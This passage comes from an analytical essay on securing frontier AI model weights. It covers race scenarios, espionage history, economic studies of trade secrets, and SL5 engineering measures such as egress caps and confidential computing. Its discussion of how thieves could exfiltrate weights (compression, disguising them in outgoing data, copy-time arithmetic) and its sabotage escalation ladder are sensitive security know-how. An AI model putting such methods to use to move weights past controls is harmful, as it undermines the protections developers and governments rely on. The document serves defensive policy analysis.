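The analogy also assumes that each side's guess about the other is right on average. But AI companies may underestimate how close both they and their rivals are to superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks). An accurate look at a rival's model could then start the race it was supposed to prevent. Supporters of the analogy answer that such errors are hard to predict, and that governments underreacted to COVID-19 before they overreacted. They also suspect that computing power will matter more than weights, which would make a stolen model less valuable in itself and more like a warhead count.

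These differences don't refute the claim that uncertainty makes rivals race, but they do show that theft is a harmful way to reduce uncertainty, because it gives the leader's rival what that rival feared.

### A two-step race, with and without theft

Defenders of weight security have their own scenario, in which a developer or country, X, has an AI agent that can automate 90% of AI research. Running at full speed on X's computers, the agent would take about 4 months to produce a much better successor, which would take about 4 more to produce something close to superintelligence, though X thinks each step could take anywhere from 2 to 8 months.

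Its rival, Y, has a fifth of X's computing power. If Y steals the agent, each step should take about 20 months. X knows less about Y's project than about its own, so X's range for Y is wider, from 5 to 80 months a step. If Y can't steal the agent, it needs 12 to 24 months to build an equivalent one before it can start on the two steps. All of these are 80% ranges, with roughly a 10% chance that the actual time is shorter and a 10% chance that it is longer.

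On the central estimates, the theft hardly matters, because X can finish in 8 months and Y in 40, which gives X 32 months of slack to spend on caution. But X believes that losing could mean domination by Y, so it plans for the case in which Y is fast and takes only 5 months a step. If Y has stolen the agent, it finishes the two steps in 10 months, and X has 2 months of slack. Without the theft, Y first needs at least 12 months to build its own agent, so it takes at least 22 months and X has at least 14 months of slack.

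X can use this slack for safety work. If the time a step takes is inversely proportional to the computing power used on it, X must keep 80% of its computing power on capabilities to finish within 10 months, but only 36% to finish within 22 months, which leaves nearly two thirds for safety testing and alignment research. X also has an extra year to negotiate with Y. If X uses all of this slack, it builds superintelligence a year later than it would have after a theft, so in this scenario weight security slows the frontier down.

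Several assumptions drive the result. One is Y's share of computing power:

| Y's computing power compared with X's | Y's finish with the stolen agent, if fast | X's slack with theft | X's slack without theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 20 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| One fifth | 10 months | 2 months | 14 months |
| One half | 4 months | −4 months | 8 months |
| Equal | 2 months | −6 months | 6 months |

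Negative slack means that Y could win even if X moved as fast as possible. Security does the most to allow caution in the lower rows, where X would otherwise have no slack. If Y has only a tenth of X's computing power, X has a year of slack even after the theft.

Security adds 12 months of slack in every row because X thinks Y would need at least that long to build an equivalent agent unaided. If Y could match the agent in 3 months through distillation, hiring or its own research, security would add only 3 months.

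X's ignorance about Y matters even more. If Y needs only 5 months a step because the steps turn out to be easy, then X, with five times the computing power, should need about 1 month a step and would finish 8 months ahead of Y. X's slack falls to 2 months only if Y might have some advantage that X can't see, such as hidden chips or better methods. If X could confirm that Y really needs 20 months a step, its slack would rise from 2 months to 32, even though Y has the stolen agent. Good information about Y could therefore add 30 months to X's slack, while security adds 12. The scenario's defenders meant it as a case for security, but it supports the critics' point about verification at least as well, provided X learns something reassuring.

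X is also reacting to an unlikely outcome. If the speeds of Y's two steps are independent, the chance that both take 5 months or less is about 1%. If a fast first step makes a fast second one likely, the chance is closer to 10%. A company might ignore odds like these, but a government might not if it expects defeat to end its political system.

Finally, the scenario assumes that X wants to be careful. If X goes at full speed regardless of its lead, it will reach superintelligence in 8 months with or without the theft, and security will only increase its lead. The scenario's defenders expect outside pressure to help, because a public that knew what X was doing would consider it illegitimate to grab that much power without safety commitments. They are much more worried about X working in secret, which strict security could make easier.

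### Early security, late security and the forced pause

The argument that theft makes winning less valuable compares a world where thieves usually succeed with one where they usually fail. Some researchers think this is the wrong comparison because governments will eventually lock down the most advanced labs, and the open question is when.

In one scenario, a company builds, for ordinary commercial reasons, a model that speeds up AI research tenfold. The company's security is weak, and China steals the model at once. The US government then secures the company, which protects its later models from theft. But Chinese research is now much faster too, and the United States races towards models far smarter than people to stay ahead. If strong security had been ready beforehand, the United States would have had a larger lead and a better negotiating position.

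A theft followed by a lockdown may well be the worst order of events for caution. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities takes more care when its lead is bigger and enmity is lower. The theft shrinks the lead, and the late lockdown then raises enmity. An early lockdown would also have raised enmity, but the leader would still have had its full lead.

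One argument against preparing early is that it could speed AI up. If nobody has prepared, a government that suddenly wants strong security might have to halt work while engineers build it, which would slow the frontier. Having the security ready in advance removes that pause. Those who favour early preparation doubt that the pause would happen, especially if AI is advancing quickly. The two-step race gives them some support, since an X with 2 months of slack can't safely stop for 3 and would probably carry on with weak security. They also think the pause would come at a bad time, and that it would be better to stop later, when AI is good enough to do much of the safety research.

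Sceptics of the timing debate, including some of RAND's specialists, expect the strongest states to get in regardless, because a widely used model has to be reachable by customers over the internet and by many employees in person. If they're right, early security work might keep criminals out, but the scenario's 14 months of slack would not exist against a leading state.

### Reassurance without theft

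If rivals race because they can't see each other's models, a leading developer could let a rival government use its best model through the normal customer interface. The rival could then test the model without being able to copy it. But it would be hard for the rival to verify that this is the developer's best model and that the developer hasn't deliberately weakened it. If rivals could verify this, they would get most of the reassurance that theft now provides, and the leader would keep its lead.

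Spying already provides some reassurance, because a government that reads a rival lab's messages may learn that the lab is far from a breakthrough and feel less need to cut corners. Spying can also serve as a crude check on whether a rival is keeping an agreement. Some people see an advantage in bad security on both sides, because governments that have already lost most of their secrets may object less to formal inspections. This balance could end abruptly if one side fixed its security first.

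Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, summarises a model of two firms that are heading for disaster unless they stop. When the firms barely trust each other, they always race to ruin. When they trust each other somewhat, stopping immediately and racing to ruin are both equilibria. Better transparency can backfire in this second case, because each firm can wait with little downside for proof that the other has stopped before it stops, and if both wait, neither stops early. Stopping becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough. By that logic, patchy espionage could be worse than either no espionage or very good inspection, and security that turns good intelligence into patchy intelligence could do harm.

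### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give secrecy a larger role. They argue that any superpower would sabotage a rival's project before it produced a monopoly on superintelligence, because the result would threaten its own survival whether the rival controlled the AI or lost control of it. Since every superpower can expect this, none can count on finishing such a project. They call the resulting stalemate Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it could postpone superintelligence.

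The stalemate depends on rivals being able to see what is happening and interfere. Hendrycks and colleagues sketch a ladder of escalation that starts with spying on a developer's communications, staff devices and buildings. Stealing weights and quietly degrading training runs come next, followed by open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and then missiles. They think an undiscovered flaw in an iPhone or in the workplace chat program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies.

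They still want companies to improve their information security enough to stop well-resourced terrorist groups and employees who might leak a model for ideological reasons, which is roughly RAND's SL3. They call protection against superpowers implausible and self-defeating. It could take years of extreme focus, and it would drive out foreign researchers. Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most American AI companies. Such protection would also alarm rivals, who might see a heavily secured project as a bid for dominance. As a precedent, they cite the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each would stay vulnerable to the other.

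Guarding weights conflicts with keeping the peace mainly because it makes covert sabotage harder. A hacker who wants to corrupt a model during training needs much the same access as one who wants to copy it. A rival facing a well-secured project would therefore have fewer covert ways to interfere, and would have to choose between accepting the project and attacking its power supply, its cooling or the building itself. Weight security does not stop rivals from learning about the project, since satellites can still see a large data centre and a spy who reads staff messages can learn about a training run without access to the weights.

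The effect of this on the pace of AI depends on the rival's response. If the rival accepts the project, security speeds up frontier development. If it attacks, AI slows down, but the attack could lead to war. Hendrycks and colleagues expect an attack, partly because above-ground data centres can't be defended against hypersonic missiles and underground ones take three to five times as long to build. Their argument also depends on governments recognising a dangerous project in time and agreeing on what counts as one. They propose inspections for this purpose, perhaps by AI systems that would examine code on site and report only whether the facility was keeping to the rules. Such inspections would make it easier to keep the weights secure and the project visible.

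### Open research behind locked weights

An agreement between governments to slow AI development would make weight security more important, according to *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a 2026 proposal for a deal between the United States and China. Each government would check how the other uses its computing power. The proposal's favoured version of the deal would also publish nearly all AI research as it happens, including code and algorithms. The weights would stay in a database that no human could view directly, with protection meant to withstand hostile states.

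The main reason for protecting the weights is that a leak would greatly accelerate covert projects. On the numbers from the two-step race, a covert project with a twentieth of X's computing power would need about 160 months, or more than 13 years, to get from a stolen agent to superintelligence. That is too slow to matter in an all-out race that lasts 8 months. But if the lawful projects have agreed to hold back for a decade, the covert project becomes a serious competitor, and published research would make it faster still. Without the stolen agent, a project that small might never develop one as capable.

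*AI 2040 transparency plan* treats the secrecy of weights and the secrecy of methods separately, though arguments about weight security often conflate them. It would keep weights secret so that nobody can cheat easily, and make methods public so that nobody gains much by racing to improve them. Its very rough guess is that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects under full openness, compared with about 14% if researchers had to stay inside sealed data centres. It accepts the larger leak because it treats bad regulation as a bigger danger than covert projects, and expects outside experts to catch mistakes that a few officials would miss.

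Publishing everything except the weights also creates a channel through which the weights could be stolen. The plan would cap outgoing data at about one megabyte per second, or around 86 gigabytes a day. At that rate, a thief with the whole channel could copy out a three-terabyte model in about five weeks. The thief would have to outbid everyone else for the bandwidth and disguise the weights in data that the system copies to the public. The cap therefore gives people time to notice a theft, and the plan treats it as only one layer of defence.

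If a slowdown of this kind happened, secure weights would be one of the conditions that made it possible, and they would greatly slow AI progress. That is a reason to develop the technology early, but it is weak evidence about how the technology affects the pace of AI while companies and governments are still racing.

### Forty-three simulated races

*Information in risky technology races*, a theoretical paper, cautions against relying too much on any one model, including its own, and urges readers to test the assumptions against real races. Although an AI race can't be rerun, people can simulate one in a game.

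*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, which three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players in teams of two or three. Some teams played the American and Chinese governments, and others played companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet or Tencent. Each turn represented about two years. In a turn, a team chose up to two policy actions and divided its research effort among technologies, openly or in secret. Teams committed to their moves before seeing anyone else's, and the facilitator then decided what happened, often with dice. Late in the game, teams could build "radically transformative AI", comparable in its effects to farming or the steam engine, and roll dice to see whether it was safe.

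Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets among the most common events across all the games, though they don't give a count or separate the two. Thieves often acted in secret, and victims frequently found out only near the end of a game that they had lost their lead. Often one bloc led in research while the other led in hacking, and theft could then succeed even when companies and their governments pooled their defences.

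A late theft changed the race immediately. Sometimes the blocs escalated to further cyberattacks or military force, and sometimes they started to negotiate. In other games nobody reacted and both blocs went ahead with their AI, each rolling separately for safety. This was dangerous because a single unsafe system was enough to cause a bad ending. If each system had a 70% chance of being safe, two systems would both be safe only 49% of the time. The facilitators came to see poor security as one of the most likely triggers of a major war late in an AI race.

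That supports the defenders, but other patterns in the games support their critics. In quite a few games the bloc in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, as Hendrycks and colleagues would predict. A well-secured leader would face the same danger, perhaps a greater one if its rival had no hope of stealing a copy. The facilitators also noticed that building up military power could be less destabilising than building up hacking power. They suggest this may be because hacking capacity, unlike an army, can grow in secret, which fits the idea that hidden strength causes fear.

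Even when all research was public, companies almost always raced to advance their technology as fast as they could. This casts some doubt on the hope that sharing algorithms would remove the incentive to race, although the plan for a US–China deal would also have governments limit the pace directly. In the few games where the players agreed to slow down or build the AI jointly, someone often broke the agreement.

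In almost every game, once teams could deploy transformative AI, the facilitator explicitly offered them the option of delaying for safety. No team ever took it, which is the most relevant result for the two-step race. Some players did pause earlier, before building the most advanced systems, and those games tended to go better. The games therefore give little reason to expect a leader to use its lead to delay at the last moment. But several teams often reached the final stage in the same turn, and few leaders had a secure lead to use.

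Such ties result partly from the rules. Each turn covers two years, so a lead of 2 months looks the same as one of 14, and the whole two-step race would fit inside a single turn. The designers also gave each team a score for hacking power, made accumulating power a way to win and let teams act in secret, so frequent theft is roughly what one would expect. They deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected in reality, and later found that the game's pace was more accurate than their own forecasts.

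The games also left a thin record of what players did. The game was meant mainly for teaching, and its three facilitators filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. They also helped design the game, judged its outcomes and wrote the paper. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these biases. The players were mostly young, educated people from Europe and North America, many already working or training in AI, and nobody knows whether Chinese officials would behave as those players imagined.

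Above all, nobody varied the level of security. To learn whether stronger security makes players race, someone would have to run the same scenario many times, assign strong or weak security at random, and count how often teams cut corners. Detecting even a large difference, such as teams cutting corners in 50% of games in one group and 80% in the other, would take about 40 games per group. That total is nearly twice the number of games the facilitators ran in four years.

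## What history and economic studies show about theft, secrecy and research

None of the simulated races varied how well the weights were protected, but the protection of real secrets has varied a good deal. Spies have stolen from some industries and not others, American states have strengthened their trade-secret laws in different years, and the US patent office kept thousands of inventions secret during the Second World War, then released most of them at once. Economists have used these differences, none of which involve model weights, to estimate how much research the protected party keeps doing, which bears on the incentive term $R$, and how fast others follow, which bears on diffusion.

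### What thieves gain

East Germany's foreign intelligence service kept records of what its informants in the West sent home. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used the records for 1970 to 1989 to test whether East Germany caught up faster in sectors that received more stolen information. They measured this by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

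East Germany did catch up faster in those sectors. According to *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022), a summary of the paper by the American think tank ITIF, one standard deviation more stolen information narrowed the productivity gap by 7.3 percentage points. Without any spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, a ratio of 50% would have been about 43% instead. Spies and investment may have gone to the same favoured sectors, so these figures are best taken as approximate. BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage*, which summarises an earlier draft of the paper, reports similar results using output per worker, a simpler measure.

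Most of East Germany's gain from spying came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information, and the gain was largest in sectors already close to West Germany's technological frontier. The spying also crowded out some of East Germany's own research. A rival that can no longer steal might therefore do more research itself, which would offset part of the delay from security.

The theft of the American atomic bomb design is a closer parallel to a single urgent project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, and several others passed details to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy of the American plutonium bomb. In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that the spying saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have built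 a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence, which implies a saving of two to three years. If the project is counted from August 1945, these estimates mean that spying shortened it by between a quarter and two fifths.

Another historian, Alex Wellerstein, thinks spying may have saved the Soviet project little time, because the project was short of uranium, which stolen drawings could not provide. Yulii Khariton, the chief weapon designer, recalled the project's scientific head telling him that about 100 tons of uranium compounds found in Germany had saved them a year. Soviet scientists also repeated much of the American work, partly because their superiors feared disinformation. In 1951 they tested their own design, which was lighter and more powerful than their copy of the American bomb.

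The bomb case also offers some evidence about how theft affects the victim's research. Theft helped the Soviet Union close the gap, and the United States then sped up. In January 1950, five months after the Soviet test, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. Defenders of weight security fear this kind of response, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the appropriability argument.

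### What victims do next

The evidence on commercial victims is more systematic. Kao and Tadepalli (2025), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, searched court filings, Justice Department announcements and news reports for cases of foreign spying on American firms since the 1990s. They found 164 attempts and attributed about four fifths of them to China. The thief delivered the secrets in 126 cases and failed in the other 38. Semiconductor firms were the most frequent targets.

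The study compared each victim with other firms in the same narrow industry, before and after the theft began. Within five years, the victims' revenue and research spending were both about 40% lower than expected from the comparison, and the effects lasted for up to a decade. Firms that spies tried and failed to rob did not decline, which suggests that the spies weren't just picking firms that were already about to decline.

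At face value, this is the critics' best evidence, because if firms do much less research after losing their secrets, preventing theft should keep research up. However, the result for research spending is weaker than the result for revenue. Most of the fall in research spending comes many years after the theft, and in a direct statistical comparison Kao and Tadepalli could not distinguish that fall from the effect of a failed theft. They also observed only thefts that were detected and made public, which may be unusually damaging.

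After a theft, research spending fell only in the less concentrated industries. In concentrated ones, the victims lost revenue but kept up their research, presumably because they were industry leaders with profits to spare. Revenue losses were also worst in industries that spend little on research, where a stolen technology stays valuable for longer. Frontier AI has a few large developers, which spend heavily on research and replace their models often, so a theft should reduce a frontier developer's research by much less than 40%.

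Another limitation is that Kao and Tadepalli measured how a firm behaves after a theft has cost it money, whereas the appropriability argument is about firms that research less because they *expect* theft. The closest evidence on expectations comes from the victim's competitors, which could see from the news that spies were interested in their industry. The threat of theft doesn't appear to have discouraged these firms, which became about 5% more likely to file a patent and employed 5–10% more scientists. Kao and Tadepalli suggest that they may have been trying to get ahead of the stolen technology or to take business from the weakened victim.

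The followers' gains are hard to find. Ten years after the first theft in an industry, American exports were about 60% lower and world exports about 10% lower, but Chinese exports were no higher. Chinese firms may have used what they stole to sell more at home, which would not show up in export figures. The failed thefts also make the comparison harder to interpret, because Chinese exports rose in those industries even though nobody had delivered any secrets. Theft alone can't easily explain a 60% fall in American exports without a visible gain for anyone else, so the export results deserve less weight than the results for individual firms.

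### When the law protects secrets

Changes in the law are easier to study than thefts because they are public and have a date. From the early 1980s, most American states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that made it easier for firms to sue people who took their secrets. Png (2017), in *Law and Innovation*, built an index of each state's legal protection of trade secrets and compared it with companies' research spending from 1979 to 1998. For the average company, the act was associated with 3.2% more research spending in pharmaceuticals and 3.1% more in computers and office equipment. Spending did not change significantly in soaps and cleaners or in industrial machinery. Across industries, spending increased only among larger companies and in high-technology sectors.

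A second legal change seems to have had the opposite effect. Under the "inevitable disclosure" doctrine, a court can temporarily stop an employee from joining a competitor if the employee could not do the new job without using the old employer's secrets. In the landmark case, which ended in 1995, PepsiCo kept a sports-drink manager from starting work at Quaker for about five months, although he had signed no non-compete agreement. Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay (2018), in *Trade secrets and innovation*, followed 353,889 American inventors from 1976 to 2003. They counted each inventor's patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited. After a state adopted the doctrine, its inventors' weighted count fell by 4–6% compared with inventors elsewhere.

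Contigiani and his co-authors also report a fall of about 25% for whole states, but that figure is much less reliable, because the same analysis shows almost exactly the same fall in states whose courts *rejected* the doctrine. A rejection leaves the law unchanged, so one would expect it to have no effect, and among individual inventors it made no significant difference.

The two studies disagree partly because Png measured research spending, while Contigiani and colleagues measured patents. If secrecy starts to protect a firm's inventions better, the firm can do as much research as before but patent less of it. In a companion paper, *Secrecy and Patents*, Png found that the Uniform Trade Secrets Act was associated with 38.6% fewer patents after one year, even though research spending rose or stayed level.

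That can't be the whole explanation. Contigiani and colleagues found that in fields where technologies have few components, such as chemicals, the average patent received about 5% fewer citations after a state adopted the doctrine. A single patent in those fields is so valuable that firms rarely give it up for secrecy. Citations did not fall in fields such as electronics, where a product may use many patented inventions and secrecy is an easier substitute for patents.

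The Uniform Trade Secrets Act restrains people who take secrets, whereas the inevitable disclosure doctrine restrains employees who may have taken nothing. Contigiani and colleagues think that inventors try less hard when competitors can't hire them, because good work no longer brings outside offers or more bargaining power over pay. In line with this, inventors in the affected states shifted towards inventions that are useful in a wider range of fields, including fields where the doctrine would not stop them from taking a job. They showed no sign of combining ideas in less original ways, which might have happened if the damage came from fewer people carrying ideas between firms.

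Protecting an asset therefore seems to encourage its owner to invest, while restricting employees discourages them. Most measures up to SL3 protect the asset. For example, an interface that prevents engineers from copying the weights still lets them change employers. Stricter regimes could also discourage employees somewhat, for example if security clearances tie researchers to one employer or if nobody outside is allowed to know what they achieved.

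Two further studies of secrecy law have different implications for AI. In *The Effectiveness of Secrecy As An Appropriation Mechanism*, Choi, Barden and colleagues (2019) found that strong legal protection of secrets makes firms' research more productive, especially in concentrated industries and in technologies with many components. Both descriptions fit frontier AI. In *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation*, Ganglmair and Reimers (2024) found that stronger protection reduces patenting more for processes, which are easier to hide, than for products. Their simulations suggest that the lost disclosure can considerably harm inventors who would have built on those processes. Methods for training AI are processes, so this finding is a reason for concern about keeping methods secret, but not about securing weights.

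### Firms under threat of cyberattack

Studies of cyber risk come closest to the threat that weight security addresses, but their findings conflict on the direction of the effect. Lattanzio and Ma (2020), in *Corporate Innovation in the Age of Cyber Threats*, used text analysis to estimate American firms' exposure to cyberattack. As exposure rises, firms rely less on trade secrets and more on patents, which spreads information and weakens the incentive to be the innovative leader. In the published version, *Cybersecurity risk and corporate innovation*, these firms also file simpler patents to speed up their innovation cycle, and the return on their research spending falls significantly.

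Lattanzio and Ma found weaker incentives to do research, but Gomes, Mihet and Rishabh (2023) found that a one-standard-deviation rise in cyber risk is associated with 3% more research spending and 5% more patents. Their growth model nevertheless implies that cybercrime leaves every firm with less knowledge and lower productivity, so firms may be spending more to make up for what they lose. The two papers' results are compatible if exposed firms spend more on research but get less for each dollar. In that case, it is unclear whether better security would speed up innovation or only make it cheaper.

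Rishabh, Mihet and Jang-Jaccard, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, address AI directly in *Cyberrisk and AI Firms*. They report that cyber threats typically suppress innovation but that AI-intensive firms neutralise the effect. They identified these firms from the patents and business descriptions of listed American companies. Many of the firms use AI but few train frontier models, so the result is weak evidence that cyber threats would not suppress innovation at frontier developers.

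Researchers also disagree about whether attacked firms become more secretive. Bocconi University's *Corporate silence* finds that firms share less about their ideas after a data breach, and estimates that this costs society hundreds of thousands of dollars per breach. Kao and Tadepalli did not find this effect among victims of espionage. Those firms filed at least as many patents per dollar of research as before and were no less likely to patent with inventors in China. The two studies cover different kinds of attack, since Kao and Tadepalli left out breaches in which the thieves took only customer data.

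That difference is a problem for all of this research. "Cyber risk" includes ransomware, stolen passwords and lost customer records, most of which have little to do with whether a firm can profit from its research. Switching from secrecy to patents would also do little for an AI developer, because a patent cannot stop a foreign agency from running a copied model in private.

### When the government imposes secrecy

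In July 1940 the US Congress allowed the patent office to order inventors to keep sensitive inventions secret. Inventors could not get a patent while an order lasted, and a law passed the next year made disclosure punishable by up to two years in prison. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) estimates that the office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, roughly one for every 25 applications. In the peak years, the orders covered more than half of the applications in radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. The office cancelled most of the remaining orders on 30 November 1945.

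The mass cancellation makes the policy useful for research because an invention from 1940 could remain secret for five years, but one from 1945 only for months. Gross compared early and late secret inventions, using ordinary patents of the same type and year to control for other differences between 1940 and 1945. He left out Manhattan Project patents, most of which stayed secret after the war.

Long secrecy delayed follow-on inventions. Among secret inventions by firms and individuals without wartime research contracts, those from 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely to receive any later citation than those from 1940, which stayed secret longer. The missing citations were mainly from patents that other inventors would have filed three or four years after the original. The gap faded after that, so secrecy postponed this work rather than preventing it. The secrecy also seems to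 have been effective, because new technical words from the secret patents became noticeably more common in books and other patents only from 1945.

Gross found that if all of a firm's wartime patent applications in a field were made secret, rather than none, its chance of patenting in that field between 1946 and 1950 fell by 27 percentage points. The drop was 40 points for firms without government research contracts and 67 points for small firms, while firms with contracts showed no clear effect. Some of the decline lasted until at least 1960, long after the secrecy orders had ended. Gross thinks the decline is unlikely to be mainly due to firms continuing their research but keeping the results as trade secrets, because large firms would then have reacted more strongly than small ones.

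Firms whose inventions the government protected from foreign copying did less in those fields afterwards, probably because the wartime secrecy orders also stopped them from profiting. That would make the result consistent with the appropriability argument. Gross checked the product catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont and found that almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949 they appeared about as often as terms from other patents. An AI company that secures its weights can still sell access to its model, so it doesn't have to postpone income as Du Pont did. The wartime orders are a better guide to what might happen if a government forbade a developer to release its best model, though a developer with a large government contract might carry on much as before.

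The delay that wartime secrecy orders caused for followers doesn't carry over directly to AI weights either. Without the orders, the patent office would have published the inventions. A closed AI developer wouldn't publish its weights even if its security were poor, so better security keeps them only from thieves and anyone the thieves would have supplied. If a government also classified training methods, that policy would be much closer to the wartime orders. Even then, the overall damage might be limited, since the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war.

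### From stolen blueprints to copied weights

A thief with enough chips can run a copied model almost at once. Soviet engineers with drawings of a bomb, by contrast, still had to find uranium and build reactors, and the Soviet Union often failed to turn stolen designs into lasting progress. The historical estimates therefore probably understate how quickly theft would let a follower *use* the leader's technology.

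The older pattern should hold up better for building the next model. The weights don't contain the methods that produced them, so a thief with strong researchers should gain more than one that is far behind. East Germany likewise gained more from theft in its most advanced sectors. The thief's own skill matters less if the stolen model can do AI research, because the model then supplies some of the skill the thief lacks.

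How theft affects the victim's research depends on who the thief is. In one of Kao and Tadepalli's cases, an employee at the Chinese plant of Orbit, an American sprinkler maker, passed its pricing strategy to a local competitor, which used it to undercut Orbit. An intelligence agency that steals a model doesn't take the developer's customers unless it passes the model to companies that sell it cheaply. None of the econometric studies measures how theft affects a race for military advantage. The hydrogen bomb decision is a single, rather loose precedent for such a race.

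Frontier developers spend on research largely because they and their investors expect future revenue, and that spending has grown fast. At that pace, even a sizeable change in spending shifts the timing of progress only slightly. If research spending doubles every year and progress depends on spending, a developer that spends 3% more makes the same progress about two weeks sooner. The table applies the same conversion to the studies that measured research spending. For Kao and Tadepalli, the conversion uses the assumption that security cuts the chance of a damaging theft from 80% to 20%. If a theft lowers research spending by 40%, expected spending rises from 68% to 92% of its theft-free level, an increase of about 35%.

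| Evidence | Effect of better protection on research spending | When a given level of spending arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Png, pharmaceuticals and computers | 3% more | 2 weeks sooner |
| Kao and Tadepalli, average of all industries | 35% more | 23 weeks sooner |
| Kao and Tadepalli, concentrated industries | No clear change | No clear change |
| Gomes and colleagues, one standard deviation less cyber risk | 3% less | 2 weeks later |

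The 23-week figure relies on an estimate that Kao and Tadepalli could not separate from the effect of failed thefts, and it is an average that includes competitive industries unlike frontier AI. Shortages of chips and skilled people would shrink it further. Png's two-week figure is better supported, but trade-secret law deters employees and domestic competitors, not foreign intelligence services, so it is a better guide to SL2 or SL3 than to SL5. Both figures also depend on how fast research spending grows. If it grew by only 20% a year, the 3% would be worth about two months and the 35% about twenty months. While spending is growing as fast as the table assumes, an effect of a few weeks in either direction is easier to defend than one of several months.

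## What the engineering contributes to capabilities and what it costs in research speed

If the threat of theft shifts progress by only a few weeks through its effect on research budgets, the gain from reusable technology ($T$) and the loss from slower research ($S$) could easily be larger. Both are direct effects of the engineering and depend on which measures the developer installs.

The group that Thiergart co-leads has drafted a detailed design for SL5, the top security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what developers would have to start building years ahead to have SL5 available by 2028 or 2029. The draft also covers sabotage and the theft of research methods, so protecting weights accounts for only part of the cost of meeting the standard.

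### Locked storage and a cap on outgoing data

The simplest measure is to keep only a few copies of the weights, on a small number of monitored servers. RAND recommends this because many other controls depend on knowing where every copy is. At SL3, staff also have to use interfaces that make the weights hard to copy, and sensitive actions can require approval from more than one person.

Central storage helps ordinary engineering a little, since researchers can more easily find the right version of a model and repeat an old experiment. Restricting access to the weights mainly slows people who need to look inside the model. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) assumed that around 1,000 employees at leading American AI companies could interact with the weights in their daily research. Most of them probably only need to run or fine-tune the model, which a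 good interface allows. Cutting their number to the low tens, as some of RAND's specialists wanted, would disrupt research much more.

A cap on outgoing data works because the weights are far larger than most of what needs to leave the building. Hardware at the boundary limits how many bytes can pass each day, and the limit holds even if nobody notices an intruder inside. If a model has $N$ weights of $b$ bits each, a thief can compress them by a factor of $k$, and the cap is $C$ bytes a day, copying the model takes

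$$\text{days} = \frac{N \times b/8}{k \times C}$$

One trillion weights at 8 bits each take up about 1 terabyte. With a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 100 days to copy them, or 25 days if the thief can compress them fourfold. Dean projected that frontier models would reach 8 terabytes by December 2026. The table also includes the looser cap from the proposed US–China deal, about 86 gigabytes a day.

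| Model size | 10 GB a day | 10 GB a day, compressed fourfold | 86 GB a day | 86 GB a day, compressed fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 100 days | 25 days | 12 days | 3 days |
| 8 terabytes | 800 days | 200 days | 93 days | 23 days |

The limit on outgoing data has to cover all sites that hold a copy, because ten sites limited to 10 gigabytes a day each can release a total of 100 gigabytes a day. The limit also protects small models less than large ones, so a developer that shrinks a model to make it cheaper to run also makes it quicker to copy.

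The cap hardly affects people who read a model's answers. At about 4 bytes a token, 10 gigabytes a day allows 2.5 billion tokens. Automated research could come closer to the limit. An AI agent that writes 100 tokens a second nonstop produces nearly 9 million tokens a day, so the cap allows the full output of about 290 such agents. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning before its answers cross the boundary, or sending out only a plan for an experiment and having a less capable model carry it out. If reasoning made up 90% of the text, removing it would raise the limit to about 2,900 agents. Giving the work to a weaker model would save more data but presumably lower the quality of the research.

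A large commercial service would exceed this cap. Generating a trillion tokens a day would send out 4 terabytes, and a cap high enough to allow that would also let an attacker extract a one-terabyte model in six hours. Tight caps therefore work better for models a developer uses internally than for models it sells to millions of people.

### Does the cap encourage better compression?

Whoever sets the cap has to estimate how far a thief could compress the weights, so research on this defence could also advance model compression. Developers already compress models, often by storing each weight with fewer bits, because smaller models need less memory and are cheaper to run.

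However, the two uses of compression have different requirements. A company serving customers needs a compressed model that answers quickly and well, whereas a thief only needs a small file and can accept slow unpacking and some retraining afterwards. A method that packs the weights very tightly but takes a week to unpack them would matter a great deal for setting the cap and hardly at all for serving customers.

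Some findings would be useful for both security and capabilities, such as evidence that a model can lose half of its stored information without getting noticeably worse. But developers already have a strong commercial reason to look for ways to shrink their models. Security research on compression therefore probably adds little to capabilities, unless it finds a method that is also fast to run.

### Confidential computing and its overhead

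Encryption protects weights stored on a disk or sent over a cable, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to calculate with them. Confidential computing stops even the computer's operating system from reading the weights while the chip uses them.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a developer can use this to run a model on someone else's computer. The developer encrypts the weights and stores them there. When the protected program starts, the hardware measures its code and signs a statement of what is running, a step called attestation. A separate key service checks the statement and releases the decryption key only if the code is the version the developer approved. The program then decrypts the weights inside the protected area, runs the model and sends out the answers. The program itself contains no secrets, so all parties can inspect its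 code. One well-designed program can load many models.

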